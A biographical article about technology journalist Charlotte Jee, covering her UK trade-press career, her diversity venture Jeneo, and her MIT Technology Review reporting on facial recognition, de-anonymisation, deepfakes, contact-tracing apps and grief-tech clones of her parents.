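# Charlotte Jee, technology journalist and news editor at MIT Technology Review

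## Work in the UK technology press before MIT Technology Review

Charlotte Jee is a London-based journalist and the news editor of MIT Technology Review. She previously worked for the British technology titles Computerworld UK and then Techworld, where she became news editor and later editor. She started at MIT Technology Review as a news reporter and wrote its weekday email newsletter, The Download, before becoming news editor.

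MIT Technology Review is an editorially independent magazine and website about emerging technology, owned by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A news editor chooses which news stories a publication will run, assigns them to reporters and edits their drafts, usually without being credited on the article. MIT Technology Review says in its events biography of Jee that she keeps up "a steady stream of brilliant, must-read news stories". She also held editing posts for several of her years in the British press, so the evidence for that period is a small number of signed articles and one informative interview.

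### Computerworld UK and the GOV.UK Verify story

Jee's earliest firmly dated work in the UK technology press is a report on an online identity scheme, published on 17 December 2014 by Computerworld UK, a site about computing in business and government. The German trade site CIO reprinted it in full the next day as *Cabinet Office seeking suppliers for GOV.UK Verify* (2014). The article gives her name but no job title, so her exact position at Computerworld UK is unconfirmed.

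GOV.UK Verify was the British government's attempt to give people a single way to prove their identity on any official website. Britain has no national identity card, and the Government Digital Service (GDS), the Cabinet Office unit that ran the scheme, left the checks to private companies. Someone who wanted to see a tax account or claim a benefit picked a company from a list, and the company looked for evidence that the person was real and was who they claimed to be. *GDS seeks more developers to boost GOV.UK Verify scheme* (Hill, 2017) mentions payment histories, such as mortgages, and photographic ID. If the evidence met a set standard, meant to be good enough to support a claim in a civil court, the company confirmed the person's identity and the department gave them access.

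Jee reported that the Cabinet Office wanted more of these companies. It was offering up to £150 million over four years and had room for at most ten new suppliers. Five had already signed up (Mydex, the Post Office, Verizon, Digidentity and Experian), but only Digidentity and Experian were checking identities in the public beta, a trial version open to ordinary users. Computer Weekly's *Cabinet Office begins procurement for next stage of Gov.uk Verify* gives the same sum but a term of three years. It puts the earlier contract, which the Department for Work and Pensions had arranged, at £25 million, a sixth of the new maximum. A framework of this kind approves suppliers in advance and does not oblige the government to spend the full amount.

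She built the story from procurement notices and statements by GDS, and she quotes no named official. In an April 2014 notice, the government had promised contracts "in October 2014". The December notice only opened the bidding, with tenders due by 6 February 2015 and awards by April, so the scheme was already about six months behind on awarding contracts.

The Department for Work and Pensions had run the first procurement in February 2012 to serve Universal Credit, the benefit that merged several older welfare payments into one. It shelved the plan later that year as Universal Credit got into serious difficulty. Officials "reset" the benefit project in 2013, and Computer Weekly later cited an auditors' estimate that up to £130 million of its IT work would be scrapped. When Verify's public beta opened in October 2014, some users could not get the system to confirm their identity when trying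 to reach the online service for European farm subsidies. GDS told Jee's readers that it had made changes in response.

That farm service soon had a much larger failure. In March 2015 the Rural Payments Agency abandoned its plan for online-only claims because a new £154 million system performed badly, according to Public Sector Executive's *Repeat IT failure as Defra suspends online farm subsidies claim system* (2015). Farmers could still register online, but they had to print the claim forms and send them in. The fault lay in the subsidy system, not the identity checks, so it should not count against Verify.

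Jee reported that GDS aimed to have more than 400,000 people using Verify by March 2015, and every central government service that needed identity checks using it a year later. She also cited a report for the opposition Labour Party, which found that the scheme was "running significantly behind the initially committed schedule" and might need review after the next election.

The tender had room for ten companies but brought in five. ITPro's *GOV.UK Verify partner scheme adds five new members* lists them as Barclays, GB Group, Morpho, PayPal and Royal Mail, and puts the total at nine. Mydex, one of the original five, never provided the service. Verify left its trial phase on 24 May 2016, two months after all those services were due to be using it and four years later than first planned, as Hill notes. Jee wrote an explainer for Computerworld UK on launch day.

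By then the sums had grown. GDS expected the programme to cost £212 million over the four years to 2019-20 and produce £873 million in benefits, according to *Investigation into Verify* (2019), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits British government spending. That return, about £4 for each pound spent, depended on very wide use, and the target was 25 million users by 2020. But the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, kept its own sign-in system and offered Verify beside it for only some services. In October 2018 the checks succeeded for 47% of the people who attempted them. That year a government projects watchdog recommended ending the programme. It continued until April 2023, and the official notice, *GOV.UK Verify*, now directs former users to the individual services for instructions. GDS has built a replacement, GOV.UK One Login.

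Jee's 2014 article was officially about new business for suppliers, but it also reported the slipping timetable and the failed identity checks seventeen months before launch. It did not predict what happened later, and a tender notice would have given little basis for doing so.

### Techworld

The main source for Jee's years at Techworld, a British technology news site, is a live Twitter interview with the technology publisher Packt. Asked about her biggest success, she said she had been "really honoured" when her boss promoted her to news editor in 2015. Packt, however, introduces her as the site's editor, normally a more senior post.

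She probably held the two titles in different years. The interview is undated, but she describes an event in August 2017 as recent and mentions scandals at Uber and Google "in the last year", so it probably took place in late 2017 or early 2018. The simplest explanation is that she was news editor from 2015 and had become editor by the time Packt interviewed her. However, the date of that second promotion is unconfirmed, and Packt may have shortened her title. She was still writing for Techworld in September 2018, when it published a guide to diversity that included several articles under her name, again without a job title.

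Jee wrote an explainer for Computerworld UK in May 2016, after her promotion at Techworld. The two sites were closely related. *Our Authors*, a staff page from about 2013 that survives as a copy, lists a single editor for both, Mike Simons, and describes him as an employee of IDG, the American technology publisher. If that arrangement lasted, a journalist could easily have held a post at one site and written for the other.

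### Jeneo and the count of women speakers

In 2017, while at Techworld, Jee founded Jeneo, a venture to get more women and people from other underrepresented groups speaking at technology events. It helped companies find good speakers and pressed event organisers to recruit panellists from a wider range of backgrounds. "Basically, blame manels", she told Packt when explaining why she started it, using the slang for all-male panels. She had grown tired of going to technology events and not seeing even one woman speak.

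Jeneo grew out of Jee's list of 348 women working in technology in the UK, which she told Packt "in many ways kicked this all off". Event organisers who say there are no women to ask could use such a list to find them. In August 2017 she also single-handedly organised Women in Tech Speak Up, an event for 300 people that Packt describes as part of a series.

In research she described as unfinished, Jee also found that women made up about a quarter of the speakers at the top 60 technology events in London. She did not explain to Packt how she had picked the events. It is also unclear whether the figure is a share of all the speakers combined or an average of the events' separate percentages, which could differ if a few conferences were very large.

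Even so, the figure is close to what others have found. Deloitte's *Closing the tech conference gender gap* cites a far larger analysis by Bizzabo, an events software company, which ran facial analysis software on 60,000 speaker photographs from thousands of professional events in 23 countries over five years. Bizzabo concluded that 78% of speakers at technology events were male. The three-point difference from Jee's estimate means little, because software that guesses gender from a photograph will make mistakes and London is only one city.

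In an article for Techworld's 2018 guide, Jee cited a report that men outnumbered women in UK technology by four to one. By that figure, women made up a fifth of the workforce, so their quarter of speaking slots was slightly more than their share. But Jee was complaining about panels with no women at all, which can be common even when a quarter of all speakers are women. If organisers filled every four-person panel by drawing names at random from a pool that was a quarter women, on average about 32% of panels (0.75⁴) would be all male. The figure rises if the women are concentrated at some events. If half the events drew from an evenly mixed pool and the other half from a pool of men only, women would still make up a quarter of speakers overall, but 53% of panels would be all male. Jee told Packt that the ratio of women to men "varies hugely across different events", so London was probably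 closer to the second case than the first.

The most prominent speaking slots could be far more male-dominated than the average. Writing in Fortune in March, Kopytoff (2018) counted 19 men among the 20 keynote speakers announced for RSA, a large computer security conference in San Francisco. The only woman was Monica Lewinsky, speaking as a campaigner against online bullying. That January, the electronics show CES had drawn complaints because all its solo keynote speakers were men.

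Jee had found that the people who put themselves forward to speak were overwhelmingly men, so she advised women to start with small events and to approach organisers without waiting for an invitation. She had also found that organisers who worked on the problem increased their number of women speakers. The second finding matters more for Jeneo because it suggests that the ratio depends on organisers' choices as well as the supply of willing women. However, she gave Packt no before-and-after figures for this, and organisers who make the effort may differ from the rest in other ways.

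Jee thought most technology workplaces were "perfectly welcoming to women" and attributed the discrimination to a "persistent minority". She had seen little progress since she started out, and traced part of the problem to schools, which experts she had interviewed said too often discouraged girls from technical careers. She thought the scandals at Uber and Google had finally made the industry start to focus on the issue. She was more optimistic than she had ever been because she saw a great desire within the industry to be more inclusive, though it had yet to act on it. Her advice to employers included getting the support of senior managers and publishing data on their own staff.

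She developed that advice a year or so later. In *The Complete Guide to Diversity in Technology*, Jee (2018) argued that the lack of diversity was a financial issue as well as a moral one, and pointed to "a plethora of evidence" that diverse companies make higher profits. Her introduction cites none of it, and a link between diversity and profit would not by itself show which causes the other. The practical articles are stronger. For one of them, she and Emer Coleman drew on conversations with more than 50 women in the industry. They explain that women in technology change jobs less often than men because moving is riskier for them, so they want to know a lot about a job before they apply. Jee and Coleman therefore advise employers to include the salary range in the advertisement and spell out their parental leave, since candidates fear that asking about leave will make them look uncommitted.

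Her article on events centres on a pledge launched by the software company Softwire. Signatories promised never to actively support a paid event or panel with "zero diversity", which Jee called a bare minimum. Softwire's managing director, Zoe Cunningham, encouraged people to go further. She explained that if two or three speakers at every event accepted only on condition that the line-up had some diversity, organisers who ignored the issue would have a much harder job. She advised organisers to count their past speakers as a baseline and then set a target for the next event. She also suggested funding speakers who cannot afford to attend and training those with little experience of panels.

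Jee's guide does not mention Jeneo or give a final figure for the 60 London events, though it would have been a natural place for one. It is unconfirmed whether she completed the research or how long Jeneo continued. She still covered the subject after leaving Techworld, writing at MIT Technology Review about what a feminist internet might look like.

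## Reporter at MIT Technology Review and writer of The Download

Jee probably joined MIT Technology Review in late 2018 or early 2019, but the exact date is unconfirmed. Techworld was still publishing her work in September 2018, and she was reporting for MIT Technology Review by July 2019. The magazine's events biography, *Charlotte Jee*, gives no starting date and mentions only "several years as a news reporter" alongside the newsletter.

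MIT Technology Review's *Our Team* and *Our mission*, two staff lists from Gideon Lichfield's time as editor in chief, both give Jee's title as "Reporter, News". *Our Team* lists Niall Firth as news editor. *Our mission* must be later because it includes an editor for a pandemic technology project. Several colleagues specialized, such as Karen Hao in AI and Neel V. Patel in space, while Jee covered general news, including policing, elections and public health.

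### The Download

The Download links first to the magazine's own new articles and then to technology news published elsewhere. The format is best documented in editions by Rhiannon Williams, the next known writer. An edition from December 2022 began with a short summary of a colleague's article about spam on Twitter and a link to the full text. A numbered list of "must-reads" followed, starting with Elon Musk's promise to step down as Twitter's chief executive. Each entry gave the news in a line or two and named the outlet, with a dollar sign if readers had to pay. Some entries had further links underneath.

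Jee's short news items were just as concise. Her July 2019 report on face recognition runs to about 200 words, and most of its paragraphs open with a label, such as "The news" or "Police pushback", so readers can skim it. It ends with an invitation to sign up for The Download.

Jee probably handed The Download over to Williams in spring 2022. Williams's first day at the magazine was Monday 21 March, according to *MIT Tech Review hires Williams as a reporter* (Roush, 2022), though Williams may not have taken on the newsletter at once. By 2025 it went to nearly 250,000 people at 8am US Eastern time, and 38% of them, or about 95,000, opened it, according to the magazine's entry in the Online Journalism Awards' *MIT Technology Review Newsletter Portfolio* (2025). Comparable figures for Jee's years are unconfirmed.

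Four subjects she covered in 2019 and 2020 give a fair idea of her reporting. The original stories carried her byline, though reposted copies often omit it.

### Face recognition in London

Live face recognition software compares each face in a passing crowd with a watchlist of photographs and alerts the police when it finds a likely match. Officers in a control room then compare the two pictures and decide whether colleagues on the street should stop the person.

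London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Two University of Essex academics observed the last six, in Stratford, Soho and Romford, from the control rooms and at the briefings before and after. Fussey and Murray (2019), in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, counted 46 alerts. They excluded three that came before the street teams were in place and one that repeated an earlier match, leaving 42.

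Jee's MIT Technology Review story *London police's face recognition system gets it wrong 81% of the time* took its headline from the system's 42 matches, of which eight were correct. Officers rejected 16 of the matches as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four of them, usually in the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, 14 were the wrong person. Jee also reported the police's reply that the system made an error in only one in 1,000 cases, and noted that they had not explained how they got that number.

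The likely explanation is that they divided by everyone the cameras had scanned. Fussey and Murray describe this method and note that it gives a far lower rate, because the cameras normally scan many thousands of faces an hour and rarely produce an alert. If all 34 unconfirmed alerts were mistakes, a rate of one in 1,000 would require 34,000 scanned faces, which is plausible for six trials. The same trials can therefore produce very different error rates:

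| What counts as an error | Divided by | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts not confirmed as correct (34) | All alerts analysed (42) | 81% |
| Wrong people stopped (14) | All people stopped (22) | 64% |
| Alerts that officers rejected (16) | All alerts analysed (42) | 38% |
| False alerts | All faces scanned | About 0.1%, according to the police |

Within days, Techdirt's *London Metropolitan Police's Facial Recognition System Is Now Only Misidentifying People 81% Of The Time* (2019) covered the story and called the police's statistics "literally unbelievable". The police's arithmetic is plausible, though, because it gives the chance that a passer-by will set off a false alert, which is tiny because almost nobody in the crowd is on the watchlist. The 64% figure would matter much more to someone the police had just stopped.

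Nobody checked the identity of 20 of the 42 people, so the 81% error rate is right only if all 20 of those matches were wrong. If all 20 were correct, the system was wrong a third of the time. Fussey and Murray are careful to call the eight matches "verifiably correct", but Jee was less careful when she wrote that the vast majority of the people flagged were not on a wanted list. She cited Sky News for the counts.

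She opened with the legal finding, arguably the more important one. Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would rule the trials unlawful, since no law explicitly authorised them and the watchlist criteria were vague. Some watchlist entries were also out of date, so officers stopped people over serious offences that the courts had already dealt with, then arrested them for lesser ones. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against a different force, South Wales Police, over its use of the technology.

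The Metropolitan Police have kept using live facial recognition. Zoë Garbett, a member of the London Assembly, objects to its growth. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026) compares walking past the cameras to "being part of an identification parade" and argues that the police deploy them disproportionately in certain areas.

### Anonymised data

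Later in July 2019 Jee reported on how easy it is to trace supposedly anonymous data back to a person. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *You're Very Easy To Track Down, Even When Your Data Has Been 'Anonymized'*, she explained that organisations sharing data usually delete names, phone numbers and email addresses. They may also make the remaining details less precise or add random errors, known as noise. Many also release only a sample of their records, so if a record seems to match a particular person, they can argue that it may belong to someone outside the sample with the same details.

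Researchers at Imperial College London and the University of Louvain built a machine-learning model to test that argument. The model learns from an incomplete data set how common each characteristic is and which ones tend to occur together. It then estimates the chance that a matching record belongs to the person in question. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *"Anonymous" Data Won't Protect Your Identity* that a match on 15 characteristics, such as age, gender and marital status, would be right for 99.98% of Americans.

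A simplified calculation shows why 15 characteristics are enough. If each had five equally common values and none were related, there would be 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, possible combinations for some 330 million Americans, and about 99% of people would have a unique combination. With four values each, about 74% would. In reality, some values are more common than others and the characteristics are related (few teenagers are widowed, for example), so the researchers needed a model to estimate the true figure.

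The 99.98% figure applies only if the person searching already knows the 15 facts. That is a real limit, but a weaker one than it seems, because companies hold far more than 15 facts about a person. In 2017 a marketing analytics firm accidentally published 248 attributes for each of 123 million American households, according to Scientific American.

The law does not clearly support the researchers' position. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes is not automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. That depends largely on whether the recipient has reasonable means of identifying the people.

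### A deepfake campaign video in Delhi

In February 2020, Jee reported on Manoj Tiwari, an Indian politician who had ordered a deepfake of himself. A deepfake is a video, image or recording that software has made or altered to show someone doing or saying something they did not. Tiwari led the Delhi branch of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), India's ruling party. On 7 February, the day before the city voted, two 44-second videos of him attacking its chief minister, Arvind Kejriwal, spread on WhatsApp, one in English and the other in Haryanvi, a Hindi dialect. VICE's *Deepfakes by BJP in Indian Delhi Election Campaign* revealed shortly before Jee's report that both were fake.

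The party had hired a local company, Ideaz Factory, to reach the many migrant workers in Delhi who speak Haryanvi. According to *And I Approve of This Deepfake*, Tiwari first recorded a message in Hindi. A voice artist then imitated him in Haryanvi, and software trained on footage of Tiwari speaking changed his mouth movements to fit the new words. The video expressed Tiwari's actual opinion of Kejriwal but misled viewers into thinking he spoke their dialect.

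The videos reportedly reached about 15 million people through 5,800 WhatsApp groups. That figure is uncertain because WhatsApp then limited groups to 256 members. Even if every group was full and no one belonged to two, the videos would have reached fewer than 1.5 million people directly, so the other 90% must have come from forwarding or an overestimate. The BJP won only eight of the 70 seats.

By India's 2024 general election, such videos were cheap and common, and many were made without their subjects' consent. New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections* recalls the Tiwari videos as an early warning. It also describes a clip of the actor Ranveer Singh, altered to turn his praise for Prime Minister Narendra Modi into criticism. Schneier on Security's *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes* is more positive, arguing that deepfakes made with the subject's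 consent are likely to make democracy more accessible, for instance through personalised calls to voters. Tiwari's video fits that description, though his viewers had no way of knowing it. In February 2026, India introduced rules requiring labels on AI-generated content.

### Covid contact-tracing apps

During the first year of the pandemic, many governments released apps to warn people who had been near someone with covid-19. Phones running such an app exchange codes over Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, and store the codes they receive. When a user tests positive, the system alerts phones that were close to theirs for long enough. Stanford FSI's *Contact-tracing App Curbed Spread of COVID in England and Wales* gives the example of two metres for 15 minutes.

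In *8 million people, 14 alerts* (2020), published in July, Jee asked why some contact-tracing apps were sending almost no alerts. She began with France, where 2 million people had downloaded the StopCovid app but only 14 received a warning in its first three weeks. The 8 million in her headline also includes downloads in Australia, although the 14 alerts were all in France. Australia's Covidsafe app had not found any contacts in the state of Victoria that human tracers had missed.

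Part of her explanation was low uptake. An alert requires both people to have the app, and the Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft told her that if 1% of the population use it, it can register only one encounter in 10,000. This explains France's poor results much better than Australia's. If users were spread evenly, France's 2 million downloads would have covered about one encounter in 1,100, but Australia's 6 million, in a country of 25 million, would have covered about one in 17. Victoria had few infections to trace, with 350 cases over the period in which the app sent 21 notifications, but a shortage of users still cannot be the main reason the Australian app failed.

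The design was a more serious problem. France and Australia sent users' data to a central server, while Apple and Google wanted it to stay on the phone and restricted what centralised apps could do with Bluetooth in the background. An iPhone with a locked screen could fail to exchange codes with the phone beside it. On some devices the Australian app worked only a quarter of the time. Crowcroft also suspected that developers had set the threshold for an alert too high because they feared causing panic. Some French users complained of crashes and drained batteries, and hundreds of thousands of people removed the app.

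Jee advised governments to avoid centralised systems and consider reusing code that already worked, such as Germany's. She returned to the subject that August in MIT Technology Review's *Is a successful contact tracing app possible?*, which examined Germany's and Ireland's apps. Both countries had switched to the Apple and Google system, published their source code and kept the data on people's phones, where the apps deleted it after 14 days.

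Britain had dropped its own centralised app in June 2020 and later released one built on the Apple and Google system. Researchers calculated that the new app may have prevented around 600,000 cases, according to MIT Technology Review's *The UK's covid app made a serious difference during the winter surge* (2021). This supports Jee's advice on design and fits Crowcroft's argument, since a surge gives an app many more infections to warn people about. Jee had ended her July article more cautiously, citing Andrew Eland, a former Google engineer who thought the money would do more good helping human tracers. Australia closed its app in August 2022 and Britain followed in April 2023.

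### "A feminist internet would be better for everyone"

In an April 2021 article, Jee returned to the concern behind Jeneo, her earlier venture to get more women speaking at technology events. According to the summary on the Benton Institute's *MIT Technology Review* page, the article follows a small but growing group of activists who want technology companies to clean up their platforms and are building new ones around women's needs. She discussed it that month with Michel Martin of the American public radio network NPR, in an interview transcribed in Spokane Public Radio's *What Would A 'Feminist Internet' Look Like?*

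Martin asked for an example of algorithmic bias, a pattern in a system's outputs that treats some groups worse than others. Jee said that Google Images results for "schoolboy" were fairly innocuous, while those for "schoolgirl" were sexualised. She blamed this partly on image recognition algorithms that had absorbed existing prejudice, and called the result a "self-reinforcing misogyny machine". Platforms make it worse by promoting whatever gets a response, because trolls respond a lot. The search results clearly show bias, but not how much of it comes from the algorithm and how much from the way people label and click on pictures.

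Her other main example was Strava, an app on which people record and share their runs. Women had long warned that a stalker could use it to learn where and when they exercised, and Jee said the company paid little attention. Security researchers later found that they could locate American military bases overseas from the routes of soldiers who ran there. The researchers had used a map of combined activity with no names on it, so even anonymised data had given people away. A stalker would need an individual's routes, so fixing one problem might not have solved the other. Jee argued that the company would have had reason to look at location sharing years earlier if it had listened to the women.

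Jee found the activists' own remedies "a bit piecemeal". She mentioned Heard, a social network designed to be more pleasant from the start, and Block Party, an app that helped women deal with harassment on Twitter. Apps like Block Party depend on the platform's cooperation, and Block Party had to suspend its Twitter service in 2023 after Twitter restricted outside access to its data. Jee wanted users to have a real choice about what data they share, and she thought stronger US privacy law would help men as well as women.

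She also wanted the companies to stop treating harassment as an unavoidable part of their business. She pointed out that they already worked together against terrorism and child sexual abuse, so they could do the same against rape threats. The comparison works well for direct threats, which are easy to recognise and often illegal, but it is harder to apply to some of the other behaviour she described, such as pestering a woman with the same question, because each message may look harmless.

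Jee replied "Whose free speech?" to the usual objection that stricter moderation would restrict free speech. She argued that companies that protect men's freedom to abuse women ignore the speech of the women whom the abuse drives offline. If she is right, a platform cannot defend leaving the abuse up simply by saying that it favours more speech. In the interview, she offered no rule for where a moderator should draw the line.

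## News editor at MIT Technology Review

Jee became news editor between April 2021, when NPR introduced her as a reporter, and December 2022. The earliest firmly dated use of the title is in the 12 December 2022 edition of MIT Technology Review's *The Download*. MIT Technology Review also calls her news editor on a speaker page for a 2021 event, but that page has the same biography as a later one, so the magazine may have updated it afterwards.

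Staff changes narrow the possible dates of Jee's appointment a little. Niall Firth was still news editor under Gideon Lichfield, the previous editor in chief. Roush (2021) reported Lichfield's move to Wired in March 2021, in *Wired names Lichfield its editorial director*. *Firth named executive editor, newsroom of MIT Tech Review* (Roush, 2022) shows that by August 2022 Firth had already held a more senior job, editorial director of digital, and was being promoted again. The news editor's post had therefore probably become vacant by then. Jee probably handed The Download over to Rhiannon Williams in spring 2022, which would also fit a move into editing. She most likely became news editor in late 2021 or the first half of 2022, but no known announcement confirms this.

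The masthead of MIT Technology Review's January/February 2026 issue, *10 Breakthrough Technologies*, still lists Jee as news editor, with Firth as executive editor for the newsroom. It lists only one general news reporter, Williams, alongside specialists in subjects such as AI, China and biomedicine, so Jee presumably gets much of her news from the specialists. It is unconfirmed which stories she has edited.

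EmTech Europe's *Speakers*, the speaker list for a 2026 conference in Athens, is the latest source to confirm her title, and no later move is known. The masthead is better evidence because the conference biography is partly out of date and still describes her as the writer of The Download. The conference biography also credits her with a NEXT award for journalists under 30 from the American Society of Magazine Editors. Her employer's biography does not mention the award, which is otherwise unconfirmed.

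### Digital clones of the dead

Jee's most prominent article, *Technology that lets us speak to our dead relatives has arrived*, came out on 18 October 2022, when she was probably already news editor. It is about "grief tech", software that imitates a dead person in conversation, and was one of the magazine's five most-read stories that year. The science magazine Cosmos reprinted its opening as *Talking dead*, and Reader's Digest ran a version called *AI Means Never Having to Say Goodbye* (2023).

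She tried the technology on her parents, who were alive and well and had agreed to take part. It came from HereAfter AI, a Californian start-up co-founded by James Vlahos. Yin Nwe Ko, who paraphrased the Reader's Digest version for a Myanmar newspaper, recounts that Jee came across Vlahos in late 2019 and at first thought the experiment would be fun. It became more serious during the pandemic, when she worried that her parents would fall ill and that hospital visiting rules would stop her from saying goodbye.

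HereAfter first had an interviewer talk to each of Jee's parents for more than four hours about their life, from early memories to a first date. The company has since automated much of the interviewing. HereAfter used the answers to make two voice assistants, and a few months later Jee received an email saying they were ready. She opened them through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and chose which parent to talk to. Her mother's clone introduced itself, warned her that it was not a good listener and asked her to keep her replies short. It then offered a choice of subjects, such as childhood or career.

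At first the clones sounded "distant and tinny", but over about a dozen conversations Jee heard stories that her parents had never told her, including one about the first time her father got drunk. When she asked her father's clone for its worst quality, it named perfectionism, complained about living with an untidy wife and laughed. "For a moment I forgot I wasn't really speaking to my parents", she wrote. (She added that her mother is not that untidy.)

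The clones were most convincing when they told stories in her parents' own words, and most awkward in the scripted passages in between. Her mother's clone could not understand a simple question about her favourite jewellery. When her father's clone asked how Jee was and she said she was feeling sad, it cheerfully replied "Good!" As InsideHook pointed out, a stranger who asked the same questions would have got the same answers.

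This is what one would expect from software that matches a question to a stored answer. It does well only when the interviewer covered the subject. At 150 words a minute, four hours of talk is about 36,000 words, which is short even for a memoir and leaves out most of what a daughter might want to ask over the years. The design also explains an apparent contradiction. Jee wrote that the clones gave her life advice, but *Building an AI afterlife* (Glueck and Rao, 2024), a summary of a radio interview with her, says that the clones could not give her "present-day advice". A clone can repeat general advice that a parent recorded, but it cannot advise her on a problem that came up after the recording.

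Jee compared HereAfter with two competitors. StoryFile records its subjects on video, and its chief executive, Stephen Smith, showed her a clone of his late mother that had "attended" her own funeral. Jee found it professional but slightly eerie, particularly the facial expressions. Justin Harrison, who founded You, Only Virtual, objected that the other services make one version of a person for everybody, although people behave differently with each person they know. He had made a chatbot of his mother, who had advanced cancer, from five years of their messages to each other. It copied her phrases, emojis and spelling, but it had little information about her past, so he could not ask it about her life. HereAfter's clones could describe a parent's past but had no information about the child.

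### Grief and consent

Some people argue that talking to a clone could prolong grief or weaken a mourner's grip on reality. Jee put this to Erin Thompson, a clinical psychologist who specializes in grief. Thompson thought a clone could be a healthy way to feel close to someone, much as people take comfort from old voicemails, as long as users understand how little of the person it captures. She was more worried about people using one in the first weeks and months after a death, when they often struggle to accept that the person has gone. This was one clinician's judgement, and the article gives no trial or survey of bereaved users to support it.

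Jee's own experiment could not settle the matter either, because her parents were alive. She could tell how closely the clones resembled them, which is harder for a mourner, but she could not find out whether the clones would console her. She noticed that whenever she talked to them, she could have been phoning her parents instead. Hurtado Hurtado and Glynos, in the journal AI & Society in 2026, discuss the writer Hayton, who also tried bots of her parents. Hayton liked recognising some of their features, but the differences from her real parents distressed her. A flaw that Jee could laugh about may be much more painful to someone who can no longer talk to the real person.

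Consent was fairly simple in Jee's case, because her parents knowingly sat through four hours of interviews. Even so, she opens her article by admitting that they did not know she had spoken to them the night before. Agreeing to the recordings, as they had, is different from agreeing to each later use of them.

Services that copy people from their old messages are harder to defend, because the person copied doesn't have to take part and may still be alive. Jee gave the example of someone cloning an ex. In a passage quoted by Longreads, she wrote that companies promise to delete a person's data on request but do not have to check that the person is dead or has agreed to be copied. She warned that no law prevented people from making avatars of one another. This slightly overstated the case, since data protection law in Britain and the EU gives living people some rights to have a company erase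 their data. But her main point holds, because people cannot request the deletion of a clone if they don't know it exists.

She also reported more practical obstacles. Some services were free, but others cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, and making a good clone takes time from someone who may be close to death. Marius Ursache, who started an earlier digital avatar company called Eternime, told her that people put off thinking about their own mortality. He regretted that his own parents had never got round to recording their memories.

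### Her qualified sympathy

Jee ended up sympathetic to the technology but not entirely comfortable with it. Speaking to an artificial version of a relative still felt "slightly transgressive" to her, and some of her friends had physically recoiled when she described the article. She weighed this against the prospect of losing her parents, asking, "If technology might help me hang onto them, is it so wrong to try?" She was glad to have the clones despite their flaws, and was considering making more of people close to her.

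Her strongest evidence for the technology, though, is mostly about the interviews. She learned new things about her parents, and found it a little sad that this had taken a stranger's questions over Zoom. A family could get much of the same benefit by recording a long conversation. The software added a way to ask for a particular story aloud and hear it in something close to a conversation, which Jee valued but also found frustrating. She ended by saying how lucky she felt that she could still see her parents face to face.

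In February 2024 she discussed the experiment on Embodied, a North Carolina public radio programme. The other guest, the philosopher Alexis Elder, considered how grief tech fits in with much older mourning traditions and what ancient Chinese philosophy might suggest about its proper uses. Jee had reported a common feeling that it is dangerous to meddle with death. Elder's perspective is a useful answer to that feeling, because many societies have long had accepted ways of keeping up a relationship with the dead.

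### How the products have changed

The clones that Jee tried could say only what her parents had supplied or the company had scripted. Newer ones often use large language models, which can compose an answer to almost any question. This should fix the jewellery problem, and a modern model would be very unlikely to reply "Good!" to someone who is sad. But Communications of the ACM warns that generative "ghostbots" may invent memories of things that never happened. This may be worse for a grieving person. Jee knew at once when her mother's clone had failed to understand her, but a grieving person would have no such sign that a plausible story about a dead parent's childhood was false, and only the parent could have corrected it.

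They are also easier to make. Scientific American describes a growing number of start-ups in Asia, Europe and North America, and notes that a special app is not strictly necessary, as some people have built ghosts of their relatives on general companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai. By late 2025 the start-up 2wai was offering video avatars, and an advertisement in which a family carries on its relationship with a dead grandmother went viral. Many viewers called it dystopian. 2wai had originally intended its avatars for influencers and other public figures, but it realised that the most controversial use would attract far more attention, according to Baxter, in *If you could speak to your dead grandmother forever, would you?*

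In a May 2024 paper, Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska examined where this could lead. Nowaczyk-Basińska discussed the paper in Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital ‘ghosts’ of the dead?* The two ethicists used design fiction, inventing realistic products to think through their consequences. One of these products, MaNana, lets people turn a dead grandmother's data into a chatbot without her consent. The user finds it comforting until a free trial runs out and the chatbot starts recommending a food delivery service.

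Jee had worried mainly about the person being copied and the mourner's state of mind. MaNana adds the company's interests to the problem. A business that earns money from subscriptions or advertising gains when people keep talking, even if they would be better off stopping. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore want consent from the people who use a clone as well as from the person it imitates, and a dignified way to retire it. These safeguards are sensible, but people have to give consent before they die, and Ursache's experience suggests that many will not think about the question in time.

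The companies may also go out of business before their customers die. Jee found it reassuring that her parents' clones would still be there after her parents died, but that depends on a small start-up staying in business for decades. StoryFile filed for bankruptcy protection in 2024, less than two years after her article.

### Her remarks on AI

Jee gave her clearest general opinion of AI in a Bluesky post on 16 July 2025. She wrote that generative AI is "impressive and great at a small proportion of the tasks" people were trying to use it for. For the rest, she could not believe how much fixing and editing people were putting up with, and she sometimes felt as if "we've collectively lost our minds".

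She did not name the tasks or say whether she was thinking of journalism. A model can save time even when its draft needs correcting. If a job takes an hour by hand and fixing a model's attempt takes 40 minutes, the user still saves 20 minutes. The user saves less time when mistakes are hard to spot, because someone then has to check everything. Her complaint also applies to the tools of mid-2025, and models have since become much better at finishing long pieces of work without help.

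Two weeks earlier, on 29 June, she had reacted to a Wired article about a weekend retreat for people in serious relationships with AI partners. She called it one of the "bleakest" stories of its kind. She admired the writer's attempt not to portray the couples as "troubled freaks" but thought it had failed badly. Her reaction was far less sympathetic than her article on clones, although both concern people attached to software. One possible reason is that a clone of a parent stands in for a relationship that really existed. Jee did not draw that distinction herself, and a short reaction to one article is limited evidence of her views.

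On 2 August she shared a Guardian article about the history of societal collapse, which argued that a global collapse is coming unless the world overcomes inequality. She called it "regrettably, a pretty persuasive take on where we're headed". Her comment does not mention AI, so it is not evidence of her views on AI risk.

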